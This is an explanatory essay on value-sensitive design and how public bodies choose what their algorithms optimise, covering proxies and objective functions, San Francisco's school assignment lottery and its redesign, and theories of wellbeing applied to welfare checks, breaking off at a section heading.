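# Value-sensitive design and the choice of what public-service AI should optimise

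## What value-sensitive design is and what a public service optimises

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building human values into technology from the start of a project. Designers identify whom a technology will affect and what matters to those people, then shape the technology to respect those values. Researchers developed VSD in the 1990s for computer systems and have since applied it to other technologies, including web browsers, heart implants, phone apps and solar panels. Public bodies face a related problem when they buy or build software that ranks people for housing, school places or organ transplants. Someone has to decide what the software should maximise, and that decision affects who gets help.

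### Origins, and what counts as a value

In *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), the main book on the method, Friedman and Hendry trace its roots to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman, a specialist in human–computer interaction, and the psychologist Peter Kahn. The paper was a philosophical analysis of human agency and responsible system design that ended by calling for evidence about people's moral psychology. Friedman first used the name in print in 1996. In 1999 she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the method. By the Value Sensitive Design Lab's count, the book's first edition has 17 techniques and the second, published in 2026, has 22.

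The founders of value-sensitive design rejected the names "value-centered" and "value-based" design because they seemed to imply that values would dominate every other consideration. They wanted an approach that engineers could use alongside their existing technical methods. This suited projects whose purpose was already clear, such as work on a web browser.

The book's working definition of a value is "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, an earlier work by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, used a looser definition that included morning tea and nice manners as well as clean air. Its table of thirteen values that often come up in system design begins with human welfare, meaning people's physical, material and psychological well-being, and also includes privacy, autonomy, accountability, courtesy and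 calmness. They offered the table as a prompt for designers and did not rank the values.

The definition leaves some doubt about whether a value is whatever people care about or something they ought to care about. Friedman (2002) took the second view in the lecture abstract *Value Sensitive Design*, holding that values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. In *Design for values*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. Similarly, a council survey might show that most residents want newcomers at the back of the housing queue, but it would not show that newcomers belong there.

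### Three kinds of investigation

A VSD project combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers define the values at stake and identify the people the technology will affect. In an empirical investigation, they study those people using interviews, surveys, experiments or other social science methods. In a technical investigation, they examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or build a new system to support that value. A team can begin with any of these and normally returns to each more than once.

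An early VSD project on web browsers shows how the repetition works. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues wanted people to be able to give informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. They first analysed the concept, drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects, and broke informed consent into five conditions: disclosure of likely benefits and harms, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and a clear opportunity to agree or decline. They then checked the two leading browsers of 1995 to 1999 against these conditions. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default, and neither displayed the possible harms or benefits of a given cookie.

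The team next rebuilt parts of an open-source browser, Mozilla. They added a sidebar in which a coloured entry appeared each time a site set a cookie, and users could click the entry to manage that cookie. While testing the design, the team found that people who face constant requests for consent grow numb to them and start to accept or decline without thinking. According to Friedman and colleagues, the tests led the team to change the software and also to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction, to their definition of informed consent.

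### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders don't use the system but are substantially affected by it. The usual example of indirect stakeholders is patients, who don't use a medical records system even though it holds their private information and affects their care. Designers of these systems have often had doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers in mind and thought too little about patients.

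In public services, a caseworker often reads the score, while the person whose home or income depends on it may never see it. Friedman and colleagues borrow an imaginary case of this kind from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in which a computer checks claims for unemployment benefit by asking claimants many personal questions and looking for inconsistencies in their answers. Such a system could be very easy to use and still be unacceptable because it invades claimants' privacy.

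Direct and indirect stakeholders are roles, so one person can hold both. A police officer whose patrol car carries a video camera is a direct stakeholder on duty, and becomes an indirect one if a colleague's camera records her on an evening walk. Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so designers need a way to limit the list. VSD's rule of thumb is to prioritise people whom the system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat. Where people cannot easily speak for themselves, as with young children or some elderly people, designers should find representatives from the group or, failing that, advocates.

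### Four of the methods

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes fourteen techniques, many adapted from social science. One of these, value source analysis, produces three lists: the values the project has openly committed to, the designers' own values, and the stakeholders' values. Where the lists differ, the team can see where its own preferences might enter the design without being declared. For a council, much of the first list would come from statute and published policy.

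A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use, written to show its effects on people other than the users and over longer periods. Researchers or the people affected can write the stories. One research team wrote roughly twenty about phone software for parents of teenagers, including one in which a father secretly tracks his son, the son finds out, and their relationship never fully recovers. When Jill Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people how a mobile phone might keep someone like them safe, one replied that a person who called the police about a crime might get beaten up later for "snitching". A designer who assumed safety meant being able to call the police quickly would have missed this risk.

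Some interview techniques produce results that are closer to quantitative. In the technique the survey calls scalable information dimensions, a researcher repeats a question and changes one thing each time. For example, the researcher might ask whether someone would be comfortable with people searching public records by state, then by city, neighbourhood, home address and full name. The answers show roughly where people become uncomfortable, and a designer can use that point to limit what the system does.

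The value dams and flows method narrows a list of design options. The team first removes the dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to. It then favours the flows, which are options that a good share find appealing. For implanted heart devices, researchers used the method to rule out security measures that patients found objectionable. Researchers have generally set the threshold for a dam at around 7 to 10 per cent of stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues call this figure a heuristic and leave the right threshold as an open research question.

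Designers in East Africa used one of these tools, a deck of prompts called Envisioning Cards, in work on national health care systems, according to the Value Sensitive Design Lab's *About VSD* page.

### What it means for a system to optimise

Suppose a council has one vacant flat in supported housing, where tenants get regular help from staff, and three people qualify for it.

| Applicant | Chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year if refused | Chance of keeping the flat for a year if housed | Cost to hospitals and emergency services last year |
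|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 58, sleeping rough | 80% | 40% | £30,000 |
| Woman of 22, formerly in foster care, sleeping on friends' sofas | 30% | 85% | £4,000 |
| Man of 35 with a severe mental illness, living with his mother | 55% | 60% | £62,000 |

The council could use any of the three columns as its score. The first two contain forecasts. A model's prediction target is what it forecasts about each person, which in the first column is an emergency admission.

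The council uses admissions as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters, which here is how badly someone's life would go without the flat. A proxy can miss serious harm. If the young woman moves in with a violent partner because she has nowhere else to sleep, the harm may never show up in hospital data. Past cost is a worse proxy for need because it reflects only the care people received, so it is zero for someone whom no service ever reached.

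An objective function is the quantity that a system's builders set it to make as large or as small as possible. With *n* applicants and *K* places, write *s*ᵢ for the score of applicant *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if that applicant gets a place and 0 if not. A simple housing system would then

maximise *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*x*ₙ, subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ *K*.

If the scores are positive and the only limit is the number of places, *K*, a council maximises the total score of the people it houses by sorting applicants by score and housing the top *K*. A council that works down a ranked list is therefore already maximising this total, even if no one there has written down an objective function.

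The limit on places is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable decision must meet however well it scores on the objective. Councils can add others, such as forbidding staff to place anyone in the same building as a former abuser, or reserving some flats for people who grew up in care. If this flat is one of the reserved ones, the young woman gets it regardless of the scores.

A decision rule turns scores into actions, and different rules can turn the same forecasts into quite different decisions. One rule is to house whoever has the highest score. The council could instead draw lots among everyone whose risk of admission is above 50 per cent, which would give the two men an equal chance, or let a caseworker overrule the list.

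Even if every figure in the table is exactly right, the council's choice of ranking decides who gets the flat. Ranking by risk of admission gives it to the man who sleeps rough, ranking by the chance of keeping the flat gives it to the young woman, and ranking by past cost gives it to the man who lives with his mother. Each ranking can be defended. People in the greatest danger may have the strongest claim. A flat does more lasting good if the tenant keeps it. And if housing an expensive patient saves money, the savings might pay for another flat. More accurate data would not help the council choose between these arguments, because they are about what the flat is for. An analyst who ranks by hospital admissions because the hospital has the cleanest records is also choosing between them, probably without noticing.

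### Protecting values and choosing what to maximise

A VSD team could help the council a good deal. It would notice the third applicant's mother, who is not in the table although the decision may change her life as much as her son's. It might learn from interviews that applicants hide drug use from officials for fear of losing their place in the queue, which would mean the forecasts rest on bad data. The team would produce better proxies and some well-founded constraints, but it is much less clear that it would find a reason to prefer one column to another.

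Part of the difficulty is that VSD projects have mostly aimed for a workable balance between values. In the survey, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a tension between values as a constraint on the design space, and not usually as an either/or choice. Researchers on a Finnish project followed this pattern when they used VSD to decide how to put solar panels on the roof of a celebrated university building. They settled on "subtle visibility", an arrangement that would produce a substantial amount of energy while preserving the look of the roof, rather than looking for the layout that produced the most energy.

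Van de Poel sets out four other ways to handle a conflict of values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and maximise, as in cost–benefit analysis. They can set a minimum threshold for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can reinterpret the values so that the requirements no longer conflict, or they can invent a new design that avoids the conflict. The last is always worth trying; regular visits from support staff might do as much for the third applicant and his mother as a flat would. But thresholds may not settle who gets the flat, because all three applicants may meet every threshold the council sets. Value dams work even less well here. Any rule for allocating the flat leaves two applicants without it, and if they strongly object, the method could remove every option.

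Friedman and Hendry acknowledge this limit. They write that their account of stakeholders does not supply a principled way to weigh one person's interests against another's, and they deliberately leave the choice of ethical theory to each project. In an interview reported in the Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), Friedman similarly described the aim as a toolkit that engineers could pick up quickly and that would lead to better systems, if not perfect ones. It is fairly obvious what would be better than a browser that accepts every cookie without telling anyone, but the council needs a measure of what counts as better before it can rank anybody.

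The question is whether value-sensitive design, which its founders made to find and protect values, can also be used to determine what a public service should maximise, whose wellbeing should be counted, and who should decide. People in the field have long worried about what to maximise. In its notice for *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, which Friedman edited in 1997, CSLI Publications asked on what basis some values should override others when people disagree about them.

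### Why a public body is a different client

Most early work on value-sensitive design dealt with products, and the field's founders wrote little about what changes when the client is a government. Friedman and colleagues hoped that attention to values would also bring companies revenue and customer loyalty, and that it would help government agencies support national and community values and meet their objectives. They accepted that values can conflict with money and power in both settings.

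Someone who dislikes a browser can install another, and a firm that loses enough users will find out that something is wrong. But someone the council turns down for supported housing usually has no other council to try. Continued use of a public service is therefore poor evidence that people accept how it works, so its designers have more reason to ask them.

A firm can also choose its purpose and change it if the market changes, whereas legislation fixes a council's aims and often lists the people it must help. The council's designers cannot drop a legal duty because a tenth of stakeholders object to it, or adopt an objective that the law rules out, however popular it is in workshops. But legislation seldom settles everything. For example, a statute can require a council to give priority to "vulnerable" applicants without specifying which column of the data measures vulnerability.

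Whoever fills that gap does so on behalf of the public, and councillors have to answer for the result at elections. This gives councillors, unlike a software supplier or a design team, the authority to choose between competing aims. But elections protect the applicants only weakly, because applicants are few, some are not registered to vote, and most of the electorate will never need the flat.

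## From a value to an objective: school places in San Francisco

If a law requires a council to favour "vulnerable" applicants, the council has a value to serve but no criterion that a computer can sort by. Van de Poel and other design researchers derive such criteria with a value hierarchy, which runs from a value, through norms, to concrete design requirements. The value is what matters, such as equity. A norm is a rule about what people or the system should do for the sake of that value. A requirement is precise enough for a programmer to test whether the software meets it.

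Suppose a school district wants equity in assigning school places. It might adopt the norm that children from badly served neighbourhoods should go first when a school has more applicants than places. To make this testable, the district has to decide which neighbourhoods are badly served, perhaps the census tracts where average test scores are in the city's bottom fifth. It also has to decide what "first" means, perhaps ahead of everyone except siblings of current pupils. A programmer can then enter two invented applicants for one remaining place and check that the right child gets it.

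Equity doesn't by itself imply the use of census tracts, though. *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020), a master's thesis from Delft, describes the levels as joined by "for the sake of" and not by deduction. Anyone can start from a requirement and ask what it is for, but getting from a value to a requirement involves choices, and another district could choose differently without making a mistake. Here are four norms that a district could adopt in the name of equity, each with an invented test.

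| Norm | Requirement a programmer could test |
|---|---|
| Every family can ask for any school | The form accepts every school in the district and any number of choices |
| Children from badly served neighbourhoods go first at full schools | An applicant from a listed census tract ranks above any other applicant without a sibling at the school |
| No school has a concentration of poor children | Each school's share of children from low-income families is within 15 percentage points of the district's share |
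| Every child has a good school nearby | Every address comes with a guaranteed place within a mile |

The first and third norms can clash, because families who can request any school may choose schools full of families like their own. The test for the fourth norm checks whether a school is nearby but not whether it is good, and assignment software cannot make a school good.

Lazo shows how many norms a single value can branch into. Drawing on research into how people judge fairness in organisations, Lazo split the fairness of automated decisions into four dimensions: who gets what, how the decision is made, how well people can find out about it, and how respectfully people are treated. Lazo then derived 36 norms from these dimensions. Twelve people who used a prototype tool to design an imaginary loan system found the tool useful, especially for reflecting on fairness, and wrote an average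 of 3.75 requirements each. The exercise was small and nothing was at stake, but it suggests that most of what fairness could mean is left out by the time a system is coded.

A value hierarchy normally ends in pass-or-fail requirements, which work as constraints. When thousands of assignments would pass, the software also needs an objective to choose among them.

### What machine learning adds

Requirements are easier to test when programmers have written the rules themselves. In machine learning, software derives its rules from patterns in data. Steven Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argued in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that this creates two problems for VSD.

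One problem is that people may not understand what the system has learned. A district could train a model to predict which children will struggle at school and exclude race from its inputs, but the model might still infer race from home language and postcode. The other is that a system may keep adapting after release until it no longer serves the values its designers built in, which Umbrello and van de Poel call "disembodying" a value. A design team that stops work at launch would not see this happen.

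Umbrello and van de Poel proposed three changes to value-sensitive design. First, designers should treat an existing set of principles for socially beneficial AI as norms and derive requirements from them. These principles include releasing a system in small steps, protecting it against people who game its inputs, and giving explanations that suit the person receiving them. Second, designers should separate the values a system must respect, such as human autonomy, from those it should actively promote, which Umbrello and van de Poel take from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Third, the design process should continue for as long as the system is in use, so that its owners can watch for unintended effects and redesign it. They illustrated these changes with a contact-tracing app for Covid-19.

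The second change is the most useful for choosing an objective. A value that a system must respect can become a constraint, while a value it should promote belongs in the objective. If a district never decides which applies to diversity, diversity may become neither a constraint nor part of the objective. The ready-made norms help less, since they don't specify whether equity in school places means open access, a social mix or a good school nearby.

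### How San Francisco matches children to schools

San Francisco's school assignment algorithm follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. Its designers did not use VSD, but Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) applied it afterwards in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* to find out which values the system was supposed to serve and why it had not served them.

San Francisco's neighbourhoods have long been segregated, so its schools are segregated too when children attend the nearest one. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District, which runs the city's public schools, adopted a matching algorithm to change this. Its policy had three main goals: to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools, to give equitable access to opportunities, and to be transparent at every stage. The district also wanted predictability, ease of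 use and healthy enrolment at every school. Robertson and colleagues grouped all this into four values:

- transparency, predictability and simplicity
- equity and diversity
- quality schools
- community and continuity

Families rank as many schools as they like. When a school has more applicants than places, siblings of current pupils come first, followed by children from the census tracts with the lowest test scores. Children who live in the school's own attendance area also get some priority, and a random draw breaks ties. Parents call the whole system "the lottery".

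The district uses a variant of a procedure called top trading cycles. In a hypothetical example, there are three children and three schools, Hill, Park and Bay, with one place each.

| Child | Family's ranking | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park, Hill, Bay | Brother at Hill |
| Ben | Hill, Park, Bay | Sister at Park |
| Carla | Hill, Park, Bay | Lives in a low-scoring tract |

The order of priority at Hill is Ana, Carla, Ben, and at Park it is Ben, Carla, Ana. The program links each child to their favourite school, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. Ana's link goes to Park, Park's goes to Ben, Ben's goes to Hill and Hill's goes back to Ana, which closes a loop. Every child in a loop gets their favourite school, so Ana goes to Park and Ben to Hill. In effect, they swap their sibling priorities. The program removes them and starts again with whoever is left, and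 Carla gets Bay, her last choice.

Economists call this result efficient, because no child could get a school higher on her list without another child getting a lower one. But Carla had a stronger priority than Ben at Hill, and a stronger one than Ana at Park. The main alternative, deferred acceptance, prevents any child from losing a place to one with a weaker priority. It hands out places provisionally and lets children with stronger priorities displace those with weaker ones until nobody has another school to try. Here it would send Ana to Hill, Ben to Park and Carla, again, to Bay. Ana and Ben would each get their second choice and would rather swap. A district that picks one of these procedures is therefore deciding whether families can trade their priorities even when another child loses a place to someone with a weaker priority.

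Both procedures are strategy-proof in theory, meaning that a family cannot get a better school by submitting a false list. Carla would gain nothing by listing only Hill. Strategy-proofness was supposed to help families who have no time to work out tactics.

Both procedures are meant to satisfy the lists families submit as far as the priorities and places allow, though neither adds up a total score as the council's housing list does. Diversity was part of the district's first goal, but it enters the calculation only indirectly, through the priority for low-scoring tracts.

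That priority is itself a rough proxy. In 2017, about 15 per cent of all kindergarten applicants and 53 per cent of those recorded as Black qualified for it, so nearly half of the Black applicants did not. A prosperous family in a listed tract qualifies, but a poor family across the street may not.

### What parents and applications revealed

Robertson and colleagues began with a conceptual investigation, using district documents and the economics literature to work out what the designers expected. For the empirical part, they interviewed 13 parents and analysed 12 Reddit threads, from which they kept 128 posts by people with first-hand experience. They also used the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017, which a local journalist had obtained through a public records request.

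None of the interviewed parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many thought it was mostly or entirely random, and one said it "could be bingo in the background for all I know". Another compared visiting schools to a full-time job. Parents swapped tactics even though tactics should not work. Some people had told one parent to list as many schools as possible, while others had told her to list only two.

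In the study's application data, 96 per cent of children with priority for low-scoring tracts got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of other children. By the algorithm's standard, the children with priority did extremely well. But they enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0 per cent of third-graders (aged eight or nine) met the state's expectations in English, compared with 57.2 per cent for other children.

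The priority helped many of these children move to schools with better results than those in their own neighbourhoods, which averaged only 31.6 per cent. But it could not help when a family had no way of reaching a school. One mother without a car turned down a school because she would have had to get a kindergartner with special needs three blocks uphill in the rain. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council had also raised concerns about racism towards Black pupils in racially mixed classrooms, which might give a family good reason to avoid a school with high scores. Test results are also a crude measure of what a school offers, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge.

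Families with the priority listed 5.5 schools on average, and other families listed 11.6. The first group may have felt sure of getting a place near the top of their list, or they may have had less time to research schools. The data fit both explanations.

The designers had also hoped that competition for pupils would push weaker schools to improve. According to Robertson and colleagues, parents judged schools largely by reputation, other parents' opinions and test scores that closely track pupils' backgrounds. Popular schools filled up, while schools with few applicants lost pupils and became harder to fund. Elementary schools ended up with anywhere from 100 to nearly 700 children. Families near popular schools could not count on a place there, because some attendance areas contained more children than the school could hold.

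The interviews have a serious gap in representation. Of the 12 parents who filled in a demographic survey, none identified as Black, only one was from a low-income household, and all lived in a household where someone had a bachelor's degree. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited people with the time and motivation to take part, and that they cannot explain conclusively why families' preferences are so unequal. A stakeholder workshop run by the district could easily attract the same kind of people. VSD tells a team to look for the people a system affects most, but the team still has to get them to take part.

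By 2018 the school board had found that segregation had risen since the district began using the algorithm, though this does not prove that the algorithm caused the rise. The most likely mechanism, and the one that most worried the district according to *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), is that families' preferences were segregated by race and income. An algorithm built to satisfy those preferences will largely reproduce that segregation. The program could therefore run exactly as designed every year while the schools moved further from the district's first goal. For this reason, Umbrello and van de Poel's advice to monitor a system throughout its life applies here too, although no machine learning was involved.

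### Eight years of trying to replace it

In December 2018 the board voted unanimously for a redesign. Its resolution instructed staff to develop a new policy based on predictability, transparency, access to schools near home, equity and integration (SFUSD, 2018), but did not change the system immediately. Robertson and colleagues describe the vote as a decision to stop using the algorithm, but the lottery is still running in December 2026.

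Two years and 12 community workshops later, the board voted 6–1 to divide the city into zones. Families would choose among the schools in their zone, and the district would take account of each child's immediate neighbourhood so that every school reflected the mix of the zone around it. SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* (2020) sets out these norms and lists the requirements that the board left for later: zone boundaries, an assignment algorithm and a definition of the diversity categories.

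The district never produced the requirements. It first aimed to start in 2022–23 at the earliest. In SFUSD's *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (2022), staff called the mapping "incredibly complex" and explained that it depended on predicting how many places each school would have. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) then announced a further delay, citing "district circumstances".

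Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, who worked on zone design, report in *Optimization Meets Participation* that stakeholders often struggle to state their preferences before they have seen feasible zones, which limits their influence on the algorithm. A parent may support diversity in a workshop but discover what she is willing to give up for it only when she sees which zone her street is in. VSD moves back and forth between its investigations, which suits this problem better than a single consultation at the start.

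On 13 October 2026 the board changed direction and voted 5–2 for a system based on neighbourhood schools. Each child starting elementary school would be guaranteed a place near home, and families could still apply for special programmes such as language immersion. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* that the board passed over an alternative that would also have let families apply to other schools with spare places. In a district survey with nearly 3,000 respondents, 72 per cent said the alternative would meet their needs, compared with 48 per cent for the plan the board chose.

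Both sides appealed to equity. Parents at the meeting feared that narrower choice would hurt lower-income families and people in the south-east of the city. Board members who backed the plan replied that the lottery rewards families with the time to work the system, while schools in poorer areas lack pupils and money. One of them, Matt Alexander, argued that the lottery lets some families escape schools with problems but leaves those problems in place.

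These arguments rest on different norms, and some evidence supports the parents' fear. In 2017 about three-quarters of the children who received priority for living in low-scoring tracts enrolled in schools outside those tracts, and many children like them would have fewer options under the new plan. They could still be better off if their local schools improved enough. The district has promised to invest in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved, but that investment depends on its budget, not on any assignment rule. *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that many families doubt the change will work.

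SFUSD (2026) describes the October vote as setting a direction, with the details to follow and a final vote due on 13 April 2027. The first children to enrol under the new system would start in 2028–29.

### Does matching theory take a side?

In *The normative gap*, Hitzig (2019) criticises mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for reaching a chosen outcome when people act on their own interests and information. The criticism is based on Boston, where economists helped redesign the algorithm that assigns children to public schools. It goes deeper than a badly chosen priority or a confusing website, either of which the San Francisco district could have blamed for its trouble.

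According to Hitzig, mechanism design can put a theory of justice into practice without anyone saying so. As Robertson and colleagues summarise the point, the ideal outcome in matching theory is that every child gets her first choice. Economists often present efficiency in reaching that outcome as objectively best, although it is one of many ways to distribute school places. On this view, a child has a claim to the school her family ranked highest, regardless of how they came to rank it there.

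Hitzig draws on political philosophy's distinction between ideal theory, which describes justice in a society where people generally follow just rules and conditions are favourable, and non-ideal theory, which deals with what to do when this isn't so. Satisfying preferences looks fair enough if all families have similar money, information and transport. Suppose, though, that Carla's mother has no car and puts Bay first because it is the only school they can walk to. The program gives Carla a place at Bay, which counts as a success. San Francisco's 96 per cent may include many cases like hers.

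The result is what Hitzig calls a normative gap between the policymakers' goals and the objectives of the economic design. Hitzig adds that the design's technical form can make it harder for the people affected to object on moral grounds, and calls mechanism design a potential "technology of depoliticization".

Economists can reply that the district sets the priorities and the algorithm only carries them out. On this view, market designers don't have to pick a theory of justice, because they can show officials what each option would do and leave the moral choice to them. The example gives this reply some support, because Carla's last place in the first version came from the district's ordering, which put siblings first. If the district moved children from low-scoring tracts ahead of siblings, the same program would send Carla to Hill, Ben to Park and Ana to Bay.

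But priorities can only help a child whose family asks for the school. If Carla's mother lists Bay first, Carla goes to Bay under any order of priority. When families from different groups ask for different schools, the board cannot get mixed schools by changing priorities alone. It would have to reserve places, redraw zones or restrict choice.

Officials may also be unable to predict the effects of the priorities they set. *Mechanism Design Approach to School Choice* (2021) points out that a rule that clearly favours minority students at a single school can leave them worse off when a whole district uses it in a matching algorithm. Under top trading cycles, Ben gets the place at Hill even though Carla has the stronger priority there, which would surprise a board that thought it had promised her the place.

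Hitzig's argument about the objective is therefore convincing, as is the economists' reply about the order of the queue. San Francisco only partly supports the worry about depoliticisation. A parent who thinks the places might as well be drawn at random would struggle to challenge the priorities, but board members publicly criticised the system's results and voted three times to move away from it.

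Economists have also begun to answer some of the criticism. Roth (2026), in *School choice in San Francisco*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Irene Lo and colleagues, who have worked with the district since 2019. They treated diversity, predictability and closeness to home as goals in their own right, and used past applications to simulate the effects of different policies. Zones with reserved places would put fewer children from racial minorities in high-poverty schools and keep children near home, but would give families less choice. Citywide choice with reserved places and priority by distance could reduce segregation further, but would be less predictable. No policy was better than another on every goal, so the researchers could describe the trade-offs but not say which policy was best. Their paper appeared on 2 November 2026, less than three weeks after the board voted for neighbourhood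 schools.

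## Whose wellbeing counts, and what it consists of

San Francisco's school district judged its lottery by whether families got their first choice, by test scores and by the mix of pupils in each school. These are all proxies for how well children's lives go. A public body that wants its software to protect or increase people's wellbeing has to decide what wellbeing is, how to measure it and whose to include.

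Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that this is broader than health, which is only one part of a good life, and different from moral goodness. For example, giving money to charity may be right without making the giver's life better.

### Three accounts of wellbeing and the capability approach

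The usual classification of theories of wellbeing comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who divided them into three types. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* sets out these types and then proposes a broader scheme.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Critics object that if only these two things matter, the life of an oyster that feels a very faint pleasure for long enough must be better than eighty years as a fulfilled human being. Some hedonists accept this conclusion. John Stuart Mill avoided it by claiming that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others.

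Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On this view, she benefits when the thing she wants happens, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out. One worry is that people who have been poor for years may stop wanting what they think they cannot have, and would then seem to be doing well.

On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include close relationships, meaningful work, decent living conditions and autonomy. The theory deals with the worry about low expectations, but somebody has to write the list, and a welfare office that does so may end up telling claimants how to live.

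The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which is about what people are able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, and functionings as the capabilities they have realised. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food both go hungry, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished. Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine what a person can do with a resource. A bus pass is little use to someone whose wheelchair does not fit on the bus. Some researchers have built versions of value-sensitive design around capabilities.

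### A decision on which the accounts disagree

In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced Dutch mother of three who lived on welfare, learned that a neighbour who worked for the local social service had been secretly watching her home. The neighbour had noted visits from a male friend, who in theory could have been giving her money. The service cut her benefits, and she took it to court and won. Her case appears in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

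Suppose a similar woman has declared all her income. The office can watch her home for a week, which will clear her without her ever finding out, or it can call her in for an unpleasant interview about her bank statements. The table shows which check is better for her on each account of wellbeing. The first three measures are questionnaires that de Fine Licht and Folland (2025) recommend in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, and the fourth is a question that a service could write itself.

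| Account | Possible measure | Better check for her |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, in which people rate the emotions they have felt | Secret watching, because it causes her no distress |
| Satisfied desires | Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people judge their life as a whole | The interview, if she cares more about privacy than about one bad morning |
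| Objective list | Questionnaire for Eudaimonic Well-Being, which covers purpose, growth and engagement | The interview, if privacy is on the list |
| Capabilities | "Could you have a friend to stay without risking your income?" | The interview, because she can explain who the friend is |

The woman would fill in all three questionnaires as if nothing had happened, because she does not know anyone watched her. An office that believed in the desire theory but relied on the life satisfaction scale would miss what counts as harm under its own theory. It could avoid this by forbidding secret surveillance outright, making privacy a constraint.

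A city can use the questionnaires to compare how claimants are doing before and after it introduces a system. They would be a poor basis for ranking individual applicants, because applicants would soon learn which answers bring in money.

### Standing, weight and a say

A city's promise that everyone counts can mean three things. A person has standing if her wellbeing enters the calculation at all. Her weight is how much a gain or loss to her matters compared with an equal one to someone else, which economists can express as a number called a welfare weight. She has a say if she can influence the design. A baby has standing but no say, while a consultant the city pays to review its software has a say even though the software isn't designed for her benefit.

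The differences matter in a system that selects welfare applications for investigation. People who are poor and entitled to help but never apply have standing if the city aims to relieve poverty among its residents. The software scores only applications, so its data cannot show what happens to these people, although strict checks might put them off applying. They are also hard to consult, because the city may not know who they are.

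Taxpayers' wellbeing counts too, since they pay for the benefits. Amsterdam projected that its Smart Check system would save €2.4 million a year. That is less than €3 for each of the city's roughly 900,000 residents, whereas a delayed payment can leave a claimant unable to pay her rent. A city can give taxpayers' wellbeing equal weight and still recognise that a euro matters more to some people than to others. Taxpayers also need special consultation less than most groups do, because they are numerous and most of them can vote.

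Few people would deny that the wellbeing of a claimant's children counts, since they suffer if an investigation delays the family's money, but young children need someone else to speak for them. Their wellbeing is also hard to measure, because a three-year-old cannot complete a life satisfaction scale and her desires are a poor guide to what is good for her. Some philosophers think children need a separate theory of wellbeing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

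Future residents cannot attend a workshop. They gain if the city keeps its benefits affordable, and lose if it builds a profiling system that later officials put to worse uses. A city could appoint someone to argue for them, but that person would have to guess what they want.

Whether non-citizens' wellbeing counts is a separate question from whether they are entitled to benefits, though the two are easily confused. Dutch benefit rules depend partly on residence status, so some people who live in Amsterdam cannot claim. Their hunger can still count, for example when the city decides whether to support a food bank. Non-citizens who can claim have a legal right to the money but cannot vote in the national elections that shape benefit law.

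### Does VSD have a rule for who is a stakeholder?

Critics can object that VSD has no clear rule for who is an indirect stakeholder, because it does not define how "substantially" a system must affect someone. A late benefit payment can affect the claimant's children, her landlord and the shop that gives her credit, and a team cannot tell from the definition which of them to include. The process is also circular, because the team needs to know a system's effects to identify the people who feel them, yet its first guess about those people determines which effects it studies. In practice the designers decide whom to include, and they may favour whoever is easiest to reach.

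No rule could list in advance everyone a system affects, because a team learns this partly by studying the system. The team can start with the obvious groups, put strong effects first, following a rule of thumb from value-sensitive design, and add people as interviews and tests reveal them. Including too many people at this stage does little harm, since being on the list only means that someone will look into how the system affects them. A public body can also start from the people the law requires it to help.

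This is a good answer when the aim is to find harms and prevent them. It works less well when the list is used to build an objective function, because each added person then changes the total. €3 for each taxpayer might outweigh the ruin of several families, but only if taxpayers are on the list. After finding its stakeholders, a city that used VSD to choose an objective would still have to decide whose wellbeing counts and how much.

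### A framework for weighing harm and benefit

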